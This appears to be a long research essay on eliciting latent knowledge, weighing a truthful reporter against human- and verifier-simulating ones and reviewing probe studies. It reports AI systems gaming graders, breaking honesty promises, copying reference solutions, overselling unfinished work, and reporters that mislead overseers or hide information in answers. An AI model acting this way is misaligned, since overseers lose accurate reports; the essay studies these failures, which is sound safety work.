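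This could let T win even when b is 7,000. Suppose b starts at 900, where T already wins, and grows by 100 bits with each new predictor. Updating the translator takes 100 bits each time, while replacing its ordinary-language part with a human simulator takes h + s, or 1,200 bits, so the honest change is shorter at all 61 steps. The final reporter is 10,000 bits long, and a penalty on total length would have selected V instead, at 4,200 bits.

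The proposal fails if the predictor starts to represent the world in a fundamentally different way. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track individual cells and another might track gliders, the small patterns that travel diagonally, and there is no obvious stage in between. The predictor could change gradually by averaging the two methods' forecasts and slowly giving the new one more weight. But the translator needs a new dictionary as soon as the new method has any weight. If that dictionary takes 7,000 bits, simulating human opinion about whatever the new method represents incurs a smaller penalty.

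A predictor might avoid the jump by learning to convert between its own methods, for example turning gliders into cells when it needs more detail. A reporter could then reuse the old dictionary. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might make better forecasts by using the same bits to improve the new method, until it no longer needed the old one.

The reporter would probably translate knowledge stored in the old form but simulate people for knowledge stored in the new one. Verified labels would still push it to translate formal statements in both forms. But if the predictor represented the diamond only in the new form, the reporter could switch from reporting the truth about the diamond to reporting what viewers believe, while still matching every verified label.

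## The view that the simulated human would admit ignorance

A reporter that tells people what they already believe can mislead them only where they have beliefs. People have no opinion on many hard questions, and an accurate simulation of them should show that. Collin Burns hoped to use this to distinguish a model's own beliefs from its simulation of human beliefs without any labels. Choosing the simulation by mistake might also do little harm, if the simulated person is right wherever a check exists and otherwise admits to not knowing.

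### Burns's confidence test

Burns supposes that a search has found two truth-like features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model believes, and that nobody knows which is which. Some questions should be too hard for people but not for a superhuman model. The human feature should be near 50/50 between true and false on those questions, while the model's belief should be confidently one or the other. Researchers can therefore run both features on a batch of such questions and keep the confident one. They need to know that the questions are too hard for people, but they don't need the answers.

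One way to score the features is by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A feature that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit per statement, while one that always gives 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

A reader objected that the human feature could be confident in exactly the cases where the two features disagree. People might think they had seen all the relevant evidence when someone had deceived them or they had missed a subtle clue. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which they know people have no real opinion. The reader agreed that this might "just work", but worried about a deceptive model whose activations, after training, represented only what a human would believe. Burns had excluded that case by assuming that the model doesn't try to obscure its representations. Researchers could at least see that the test had failed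 there, because neither feature would be confident.

Burns also considered that a model might represent what a misaligned AI would say, and that this feature could be just as confident as the one for truth. Researchers who had both features could find the statements on which the two differ, which are the ones the misaligned AI would lie about. Burns guessed that simulating a deliberate liar means keeping track of the lies. If so, these differences should be easier to predict from the simulated liar's representations than from the honest ones. This test wouldn't help with a simulated person who trusts a faked picture, because that person isn't lying.

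### Giving the simulated person a verifier

Burns didn't discuss people who run verifiers, so extending the test to them is an inference. The table compares the unaided-human feature (H), the verifier-running-human feature (V), and the truth feature (T) on three invented statements. The model knows whether each one is true.

| Statement | H | V | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The smaller prime factor of this 30-digit number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
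| Of these two identical-looking bearings, the left one has the deeper hidden crack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| The diamond is on the pedestal (a thief took it and faked the picture) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Nobody can answer the first question just by looking at the number, but a person with a computer can factor it in moments. V is therefore as confident as T, so the test eliminates only H. To separate V from T, researchers need questions that neither people nor verifiers can settle, like the one about the bearings.

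Averaging over a mix of checkable and uncheckable questions could hide the difference between V and T. If 80% of the questions were checkable, V's average entropy would be about 0.26 bits, much closer to T's 0.08 than to H's 1. Researchers who expected human ignorance to produce a score near 1 might mistake V for the model's own belief.

The more serious problem is that no label can confirm the choice. Researchers can pick the confident feature and then check it on hard factoring problems when the rival is H, but they have only confidence to guide them when the rival is V. Suppose the model also represents a dogmatic viewpoint that agrees with the proof checker and assigns 99% probability to its answers on everything else. If T assigns only 80% probability to its answers about bearings, its entropy is 0.72 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for the dogmatic viewpoint, so the test picks the dogmatic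 viewpoint.

Readers of Burns's post suggested two kinds of further evidence. The first was scientific claims that are undecided now but should be settled soon. Researchers could record each feature's values for these claims and wait for the results. If a feature's values strongly favored one answer on each of ten evenly balanced claims, and all ten answers proved right, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 1,024. That would be good evidence against V as it stood when researchers recorded the values, though not against a simulator of people who foresee the results. This test also works only for claims that an experiment will eventually settle.

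The other suggestion was to test logical consistency instead of confidence. A feature that rates "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also rate "Q" as true, and a superhuman model's beliefs should presumably pass such tests more often than a human's. This approach doesn't require people to be ignorant. The earlier example of the vault's lock shows how V might fail.

### Confident guesses

A reporter can also give confident answers that aren't based on any knowledge. ARC found this problem in contest entries that rewarded reporters for more varied answers, in the hope of favoring the direct translator. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a person would consider consistent with the evidence. It then describes that world as fact.

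This reporter would firmly answer "left" about half the time and "right" the other half when asked about the bearings. It would pass a test of confidence, but its answers would be no more accurate than guesses made by flipping a coin.

Some entrants tried to catch such guessing by giving the reporter's answers to a second AI, which had to use them for a task such as working out the predictor's activations. True answers should be more useful for this than random ones. ARC replied that a bad reporter might hide useful information in its answers about things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Hiding information while keeping the answers consistent might take too much computation, and ARC gave prizes to proposals that forced the reporter to attempt both.

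I think guessing is less of a worry for Burns's search than for a reporter trained from scratch, because a model has no obvious reason to store random picks from human opinion in its activations. But even a straightforward simulator may never learn to output "I don't know". Suppose that 90% of the people who watch a scene can't tell what happened, 9% are sure the diamond is safe and 1% are sure it is gone. If only people who are sure write labels, the best forecast of a label is a 90% chance of "safe".

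More forgiving training doesn't necessarily fix this. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative. Every answer to a question that nobody can judge then has zero loss, so admitting ignorance has no advantage. They note that if training also penalizes running time, the reporter does best by saying that the diamond is in the room as soon as it can tell that people are unlikely to be very confident that it isn't there.

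### Why the simulator might be good enough

Suppose training or selection produces V anyway, and V admits ignorance. Its answers are correct wherever a sound verifier applies, and people who hear "I can't tell" elsewhere know no less than before they asked.

This comes fairly close to the standard that Christiano and colleagues set, which doesn't require an AI to explain events beyond human understanding. In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and Bob says "7" because tiny machines influenced a neuron. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people had no better one in mind. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that would have recalled it, the explanation "Bob learned it in school" is plainly false.

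*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats even "something beyond my ken" as an acceptable answer, but not a false assurance that everything happened in the normal way. If V output "I can't tell" whenever something abnormal had happened, the SmartVault's owner could stay safe by rejecting every plan that didn't get a confident "yes, the diamond is safe".

The set of checkable statements can also grow. People could deploy more sensors, and the Alignment Research Center considers the hope that an AI could help them design new experiments. Some statements, such as a forecast that a machine will break tomorrow, become checkable with time. As more statements become checkable, correct answers replace some of V's opinions.

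If this went far enough, V and T would always agree, and nobody would need to choose between them. ARC said its strongest human simulator might reach that point, but gave no argument that it would.

There may also be a way to use T and V together without knowing which is which. The reader who thought that truth-like features could be exponentially numerous proposed flagging a plan if any consistent and prominent feature rates it differently from plans that are obviously good. If T is among the features, this rule flags the faked picture even though H and V rate it as good. But the rule also gives false alarms, because it rejects plans that T correctly rates as good but people would think are bad. If an honest "I can't tell" under V counts as a difference, the rule also rejects every plan too complicated for people to follow.

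### People who are sure and wrong

The case for tolerating V depends on people recognizing when they don't know the answer, and in the SmartVault they don't. A viewer who sees a perfect picture of a diamond has no reason to say "I can't tell", and neither does an accurate simulation of that viewer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a less exotic example, a language model that always outputs what people are most likely to believe. When someone asks it for an important superintelligent insight, its output is that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup, meaning people on the other side. This is a popular belief, and the output contains no expression of uncertainty.

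Burns replies that researchers can choose the questions. That works for a test, where researchers can stick to subjects people know they are ignorant about. But when people rely on a reporter, the questions depend on what the AI proposes to do, and a search for plans that look good will favor the ones that fool people.

For example, suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans and scores each by V's probability that the diamond will be safe. For 990 plans, the machinery is too complicated to follow, and V gives 0.5. Nine are simple defenses that work, and V gives them 0.9. The last plan fakes the camera picture so well that V gives it 0.99. V is misleading about only this plan, but the planner picks it because it has the highest score. Rejecting every plan that scores 0.5 removes the 990 and leaves the fake in first place.

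Current systems don't reliably admit ignorance either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on harder or larger tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that methods for eliciting what models know are also often overconfident on questions of value.

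### Facts that no check reaches

Even if V always admitted ignorance, people might need the facts it couldn't give them. In 2020, before the ELK report, Christiano described "inaccessible information", meaning facts that a model may know and use but that people have no way to get out of it. Christiano's examples pair something people can check with something they may care about more:

| What people can check | What they may want to know |
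| --- | --- |
| What Alice says | What Alice is thinking |
| The balance on a financial statement | How much money they really have |
| What the computer screen shows | Whether someone has compromised the computer |
| Whether the machine breaks tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to observe |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |

Formal verifiers can check some of the entries in the right-hand column. A proof checker can distinguish a correct mathematical argument from one that is merely convincing. It can also show that a program, as written, never reveals a password, but it can't show that a particular computer is running that program.

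Christiano defines information as accessible if people can check it, using other accessible information where necessary, or if a model trained on accessible facts then reports it correctly. He called the second route "kind of dicey". A model that learns to predict the next day might also predict the next year, but a model that predicts what Alice says won't necessarily describe her thoughts in words. Describing them takes extra machinery, and training on Alice's words doesn't reward developing it.

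*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' motion many days ahead. They can check every prediction against the sky, but these checks don't show what the network has learned about why planets move as they do.

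Rohin Shah summarized the difficulty in the Alignment Newsletter. People only know how to train models on accessible information, but they want models that use inaccessible information.

The second route works if training on verified labels produces T rather than V, because only T makes the model's knowledge of hidden cracks accessible. A commenter pointed out that people couldn't tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one, so they would have to treat all such answers with suspicion. Christiano agreed that a false answer doesn't count as access. For example, a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms hasn't made that weight accessible.

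Christiano worried mainly about competition. A company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping the one with the better measured result would use up whatever it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. People who relied on V could end up in a similar position, with good answers about whatever they could check and admissions of ignorance about the rest. A dangerous AI could use everything it knows, because any goal it can measure will do, such as the number of paperclips it makes, whereas humans need to know specifically whether a plan leads to a good future.

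Shah was somewhat less worried about this gap. If human reasoning stays reliable over long periods, what a human would say after thinking for a long time might be a good enough guide, and AI systems could plausibly inherit that reliability. The main danger would then be an AI that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

Christiano and colleagues report that the optimists they have talked to expect either ELK to turn out to be easy or weaker AIs to help solve it before it matters. None of them was content to leave it unsolved, with people unable to tell whether a factory their AIs were building in Tanzania would make drones designed to kill everyone.

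Another commenter on Christiano's 2020 post expected that any safe system would have to give up some performance. The commenter hoped instead that people would have safe superhuman AI for a while before anyone deployed a dangerous rival, and could use that time to build defenses. V might be good enough for that period if people could check most of the work of building those defenses.

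## Evidence on whether models represent what others would conclude

Whether V would be good enough matters only if real models contain it. To compute V, a model needs some representation of what people believe and some forecast of what a checker will output. Researchers have found evidence that models represent a character's opinion and whether they are being graded, but neither is the same as representing what a person with a verifier would conclude.

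### A loss that any feature can satisfy

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can perfectly minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss while giving any pattern of answers.

The proof is short. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 for questions with an even number of letters. Give the "Yes" version of each question the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

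- consistency: (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0
- confidence: either h or 1 − h is 0, so the square of the smaller one is 0

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0.2 to the "No" version. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards only values near 0. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by rewarding values near 0 and 1 equally, which makes the term 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions produces another probe with the same loss and the opposite answers to those questions.

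V, rounded to yes or no, is one possible h, but so is the letter-counting rule. A linear probe can compute a rule only if the activations contain the right information, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't guarantee this. The theorems refute the argument that a low CCS loss indicates truth, but they aren't evidence that a model represents V.

### Alice's opinion

The same researchers then tested what label-free methods find in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

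In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen view of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of her view in Chinchilla, but took about five mentions in a model with instruction training.

An opinion in the prompt can be more prominent in the activations than the right answer, but that doesn't show that the model represents what Alice, the person given the opinion, believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is". Probes trained with labels still worked well, which makes sense because a random opinion is wrong half the time, so a few labels are enough to rule it out.

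Another experiment more closely resembles the problem with V. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she gave the wrong topic because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include Alice's answer for the text being tested, so the model had to infer it. Almost half of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's answers on company texts, although CCS did well on the other topics.

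Suppose the only available labels were for texts that aren't about companies. A probe for the correct topic and a probe for Alice's answer would both match every label, then give opposite answers on company texts. This is the tie between T and V on a small scale, with "not about a company" in place of "checkable". It suggests that a linear probe can sometimes read a feature that follows the truth on one class of items and a person's answers on another. But here the prompt spelled out the rule for switching, and even then the result was not robust. Two other label-free methods mostly kept to the correct topic, and so did CCS on the model with instruction training. (Later "quirky model" experiments used fine-tuning, not a prompt, to teach models a character's mistakes.)

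Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency tests won't solve the problem, because if a model can simulate a person with coherent beliefs, those beliefs will pass the same tests as knowledge does. This argument is plausible and strengthens the "hundreds of viewpoints" objection, but the Alice experiments support it only weakly if the probes were only matching words.

### Beliefs that nobody states

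Stories about false beliefs provide better evidence. For example, a character puts keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone else then moves them to a shelf. The character still believes the keys are in the drawer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies of this kind from 2024. The first trained linear probes on activations from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and the probes could decode the character's belief separately from the true state of the world. Pushing the models' activations along the probes' directions changed how well they answered questions about beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found something similar in LLaVA-Next-Video, a video model whose activations formed a distinct cluster for each combination of the character's belief and the other belief label.

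These results resemble the case in which a thief fakes the camera picture, because someone has been fooled and the model represents both what that person believes and what really happened. So even fairly small models can represent something like H, the unaided-human feature, at least when a story makes clear what the person has seen.

The second 2024 study found that these representations improve with model size and instruction training. It also found that the representation of the true state was fairly stable, while the representation of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. If the same is true of H and V, a search that tried many prompts might favor T.

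Models can also respond to whether a claim is true when asked whether someone believes it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested whether models would confirm a belief that a user had just stated. When the belief was false, models often checked the claim instead and failed to confirm that the user held it. Adding one instruction improved their accuracy. The opposite happened with Alice's film reviews, so neither truth nor opinion is always more prominent.

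A closer test of V would use a story in which the character runs a proof checker. The model would have to infer that the checker changes the character's mind about a theorem but not about where the keys are.

### Truth as what reliable people say

T and human opinion may not be cleanly separate. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood by learning which kinds of writer tend to be reliable. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and a model can represent them as a single "truthful persona".

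In the first experiment, Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, answered the TruthfulQA questions. Before the model wrote any of its answer, a linear probe using only its activations on the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%.

Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions raised its share of truthful answers on the remaining questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The training questions had no factual connection to the test questions, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the model seems to have learned something general about being truthful.

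Finally, they trained small models from scratch on equations written by four invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, for example addition and subtraction. In one version, two agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and the other two at most 20% of the time. In another, each agent was reliable on a different set of operators. Probes were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully in the first version, which had a consistent group of reliable agents to learn from.

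Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most domain experts accept. Experts run checks, but they also have opinions about things they can't check. A feature for what experts would write could therefore look a lot like V, although this is an inference and the experiments didn't involve verifiers.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that, with enough training, models also develop a representation of truth that doesn't depend on wording, though it appears more slowly. This makes it less likely that truth probes detect only a formal style. But the paper describes existing models' simple notion of truth as consistency with the majority of training examples, and the majority can be wrong.

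The role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues suggest some mixing of truth and opinion. After the model was fine-tuned to play historical characters, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the truth probe's 0-to-1 scale. Fine-tuning added only 0.05, so these beliefs must have scored about 0.38 beforehand. The probe may partly track what people have believed, but the model might also just be less sure that these statements are false. Sturgeon and colleagues also note that such probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

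When the model played a character, the probe also shifted in favor of falsehoods the character would have accepted, relative to ones the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters, with both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. So a character's opinions do seem to affect the truth probe slightly.

Other persona research is about how a speaker behaves. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) averaged a model's activations while it played roles such as "whistleblower", "spin doctor" and "flatterer". The averages separated harmful roles from harmless ones, and probes built on them often transferred better to new datasets. But a model could represent what kind of person is speaking without representing that person's answer to each question.

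### Awareness of a grader

The best reason to expect V is that models are trained against automatic graders, and there is good evidence that models take their graders into account. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what its grader rewards. A late training checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

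Their early experiments also showed that a model can easily confuse different people's preferences. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents claiming that EU law required a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore had to put two authorities in direct conflict to tell which one a model was following. Anyone looking for a grader's verdict inside a model would similarly need cases where the verdict and the truth conflict.

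In June 2026, Anthropic published a study that used a tool to translate a model's activations into text. The model was a version of Claude Mythos 5 that differed from the released one. For each coding episode in training, researchers ran the tool on 50 random points in the model's output, and another model judged whether the translations showed awareness of a grader. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in the environments most open to grader exploitation, about 24% of episodes showed this awareness and 6% showed an intention to exploit the grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in its own text.

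The translations can be unreliable, so Anthropic also built probes by comparing pairs of prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without a mention of grading. These probes gave higher readings on the episodes that the translation tool had flagged. Grader awareness increased during training. Steering the model away from it lowered the model's reward and made behaviors such as announcing that it was following instructions less likely. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on the solutions themselves.

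This is strong evidence that the model represents being graded and that this representation affects its behavior. It is much weaker evidence that the model represents the grader's verdict on each answer. One example comes closer to showing the latter. When the model copied a reference solution it had found, the translated text described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. However, this is a single example, and the translation tool sometimes produces fabricated text.

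Anthropic also found little grader awareness when people used the model for real work. If the model predicted the grader's verdict only when it seemed to be in training, it might not do so when someone asked about a diamond.

Two other results show that models have a similar awareness of their situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where chance is 0.5. However, the test prompts came from mathematics and trivia benchmarks and the ordinary ones from chat logs, so differences in subject matter may have helped. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* compared activations on prompts promising automatic grading with those on prompts promising a human evaluator. Steering toward automatic grading made the model's behavior worse. V would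 need a roughly similar switch between tasks that a program can check and tasks that people judge, though in this comparison the prompts stated which kind of grading applied.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation group METR concluded in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had mainly been trying to learn how it was scored. This behavior doesn't show that a model has a separate feature for the scorer's verdict. An agent might look for the scoring code because it can't predict the score, and then use the code to work out the result in its written reasoning. Experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues also show that behavior and representations can be only loosely connected. Models given the most thorough character training defended their characters' false beliefs 62% of the time. Models that had become broadly misaligned through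 fine-tuning defended false statements 56% of the time, yet their truth representations had shifted more than twice as far.

### Verdicts on particular answers

Some probes do predict judgments of individual answers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used a linear probe to pick which of two replies human raters preferred. The probe was right on 61.5% of 8,000 pairs, compared with 53.2% for a simple rule based on length and the size of the activations. People often prefer correct replies, so a probe that partly tracked correctness could get a similar score.

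In medicine, people grade the evidence for a claim as high, moderate, low or very low, using a procedure somewhat like a verifier. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that models' activations contain information about these grades that is missing from the models' answers when they are asked for one. Of these results, this may come closest to what a person following a set procedure would conclude. However, a well-informed model should be more confident in claims with strong evidence, so the probe might be detecting the model's own confidence.

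Mathematics and coding have exact verifiers, but in these fields the verdict and the truth usually agree. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that linear probes can predict, while a model is still reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct. With an exact checker, the same probes predict the verdict equally well.

Imperfect tests make it possible to separate them:

| Program | Correct? | Passes the visible tests? |
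| --- | --- | --- |
| Works properly | Yes | Yes |
| Has the tests' expected outputs written into it | No | Yes |
| Works properly, but one of the tests is wrong | Yes | No |
| Doesn't work | No | No |

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) includes a probe trained on the first two kinds of program. Both kinds pass the visible tests, so a probe that distinguishes them must be using information other than the tests' verdict. A probe for the verdict would have to group the first two kinds and separate them from the last two. Finding such a probe would show that the model represents the verdict separately from correctness.

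Even that wouldn't establish that the model contains V, because V also has to match human opinion when there is no verifier. A direct test could use the four kinds of statement from the earlier argument about linear probes: checkable and uncheckable claims that people wrongly believe, and checkable and uncheckable claims that people wrongly reject. A linear probe given only T, H and a marker for checkable statements could get at most three of the four kinds right, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 75% with equal numbers of each. If a probe trained to match V scored well above that on new subjects, the model would probably already have combined T, H and checkability to some extent.

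*Decodability is Not Causality* argues that a probe can read information that doesn't drive the model's behavior. Researchers would therefore need steering experiments to tell whether the model used V. But V is a problem for choosing a truth feature as soon as a probe can read it, because a search could return V whether or not the model uses it.

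## Evidence on whether reporters trained on checkable items stay truthful elsewhere

If a model contains both T and V, which one a reporter learns from verified labels depends on the training method. Hoping it learns T is a case of easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a model on items they can check and then rely on it for items they can't. Several experiments have used roughly this setup to test whether a model learns truth or a rival feature, but none has used V as the rival.

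### A professor's opinion

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues gave each method a language model trained only to predict text, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and labelled examples of an easy one. In the main test, the hard task was to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. The easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another. A one-line program can check those statements, so a probe trained on them is very close to a reporter trained on verified labels.

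They compared several kinds of method:

- Prompting asks the model for its verdict. A "bootstrapped" version adds other examples to the prompt, labelled with the model's own earlier verdicts, and repeats the process.
- Label-free probes use only the hard task. One is CCS, and another uses the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most.
- The easy-to-hard probe trains only on the number comparisons.
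- A hybrid probe minimizes a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the ordinary labelled loss on the number comparisons.
- Ensembles combine 128 or 256 probes. In one version, probes that do better on the number comparisons get more weight, which amounts to searching for features first and then using verified labels to choose among them.

The researchers then added to each prompt a line in which a professor backs one of the two solutions, picked at random. On Llama 3.1 8B, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distraction was extra punctuation in one of the solutions, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

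The number comparisons never mention a professor, so a probe for truth and a probe that follows a professor whenever there is one would fit those labels equally well, much as T and V do. The drop in accuracy shows that someone's opinion can make a method less truthful when nothing in the labels prevents it. But the drop isn't only due to easy-to-hard training, because some of the affected methods never used the number comparisons.

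The methods did worse on real political statements, each of which had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it was about correctness, the same was true of every method except the ensembles built from contrast-pair directions. One reason may be that an 8-billion-parameter model can identify a left-wing statement more easily than it can retrieve whether the statement is accurate, and no reporter can extract information the model doesn't contain.

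Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could recognize questions without a right answer. They mixed mathematics solutions with claims about values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Correct solutions should get high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value claims something in between. The measure was:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

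G is the set of scores on the mathematics solutions, X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores on value claims, and Var is the variance. Relative confidence is 100% if every value claim's score equals the mean of G. It is 50% if the value claims' scores have the same distribution as G.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the average scores on value claims and mathematics are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that the value-claim scores have two thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores. Some of these methods still ranked mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. None of these methods reliably preserves a signal of when the reporter lacks knowledge.

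CCS failed differently. It mostly separated the mathematics from the political claims, so it had learned which dataset an example came from. The mathematics was checkable and the political value claims weren't, so CCS had found something close to the marker for checkability that V needs. But the datasets also differ in subject and style, and either difference would be enough to explain the result.

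Verified material can also be one-sided, as in a library of proved theorems, which contains only true statements. When all the mathematics solutions in the unlabelled training set were correct, CCS and the other label-free probe did significantly worse than on a balanced set. When all were incorrect, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers. Hybrids and ensembles sometimes improved on the older methods, but none was reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the labels used to detect them in this study.

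### Finding a whole set of labels at once

Wen and colleagues report better results in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a complete set of labels that the model finds coherent, using the score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

P is the model's probability for a label when it sees all the others as examples, and α is a weight. For 100 labels, the sum of the natural logs of these probabilities is about −10.5 if the model predicts each label with probability 0.9, and about −51 if it predicts each with probability 0.6. The search therefore favors labels that follow a single rule the model recognizes. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time.

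One task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, where the other was written by a woman. Human annotators got 60% right. A model using the labels from the search got 80% right, about the same as with the true labels, so the search had clearly found something other than human opinion. But 60% is close to guessing, so there was hardly any confident human belief for the search to find instead.

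TruthfulQA is a tougher test in this respect because it includes popular misconceptions. On it, the method came within about a percentage point of the 92.0% accuracy achieved by training on the true labels. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models' original training data included some of the test material, but they give reasons to think this doesn't explain their results.

They also built a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so searching for coherent labels could not uncover that definition. A few labels would have helped on this task, but they would not help distinguish T from V.

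On TruthfulQA with Llama 8B, starting the search from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search corrected them as it ran. Starting from a few verified labels would probably also have little effect on the result, unless researchers kept those labels unchanged throughout the search.

Nobody has tried running the search with fixed verified labels on a mixture of checkable and uncheckable items. The labels would count against H, and the choice between T and V would depend on which the model could extend more confidently to the remaining items. A preference for coherence might favor T, because T follows one rule throughout while V changes rules at the edge of S. But a model trained against graders whose rules also change there might predict V just as easily.

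### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) is the closest controlled test. It fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". It used 12 datasets and eight base models, which gave 96 quirky models. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so Bob calls "37 + 15 = 62" true and "37 + 15 = 52" false.

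In the key experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They point out that a probe trained this way could learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. These agree whenever Alice is in the prompt, so the labels don't favor either.

The best kind of probe scored 0.79 on average. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap recovered is therefore:

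(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The paper reports 75%, calculated from unrounded scores. The best kind of probe recovered 89% when trained and tested on questions of every difficulty.

This is evidence that a probe can learn to track the truth even when its training labels don't rule out the alternative. A probe trained on the correct labels in Bob's prompts did almost as well as one trained in Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), so the correct answers were in the activations even when Alice wasn't in the prompt. Before running the experiment, the researchers had considered that they might not be, in which case no probe could have recovered them.

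With the same labels, probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers chose the layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They took the earliest one whose margin over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If chance was 0.50 and the best layer scored 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. People with only verified labels could use the same rule.

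Label-free methods did worse. CCS and a similar method each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36%, respectively, when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

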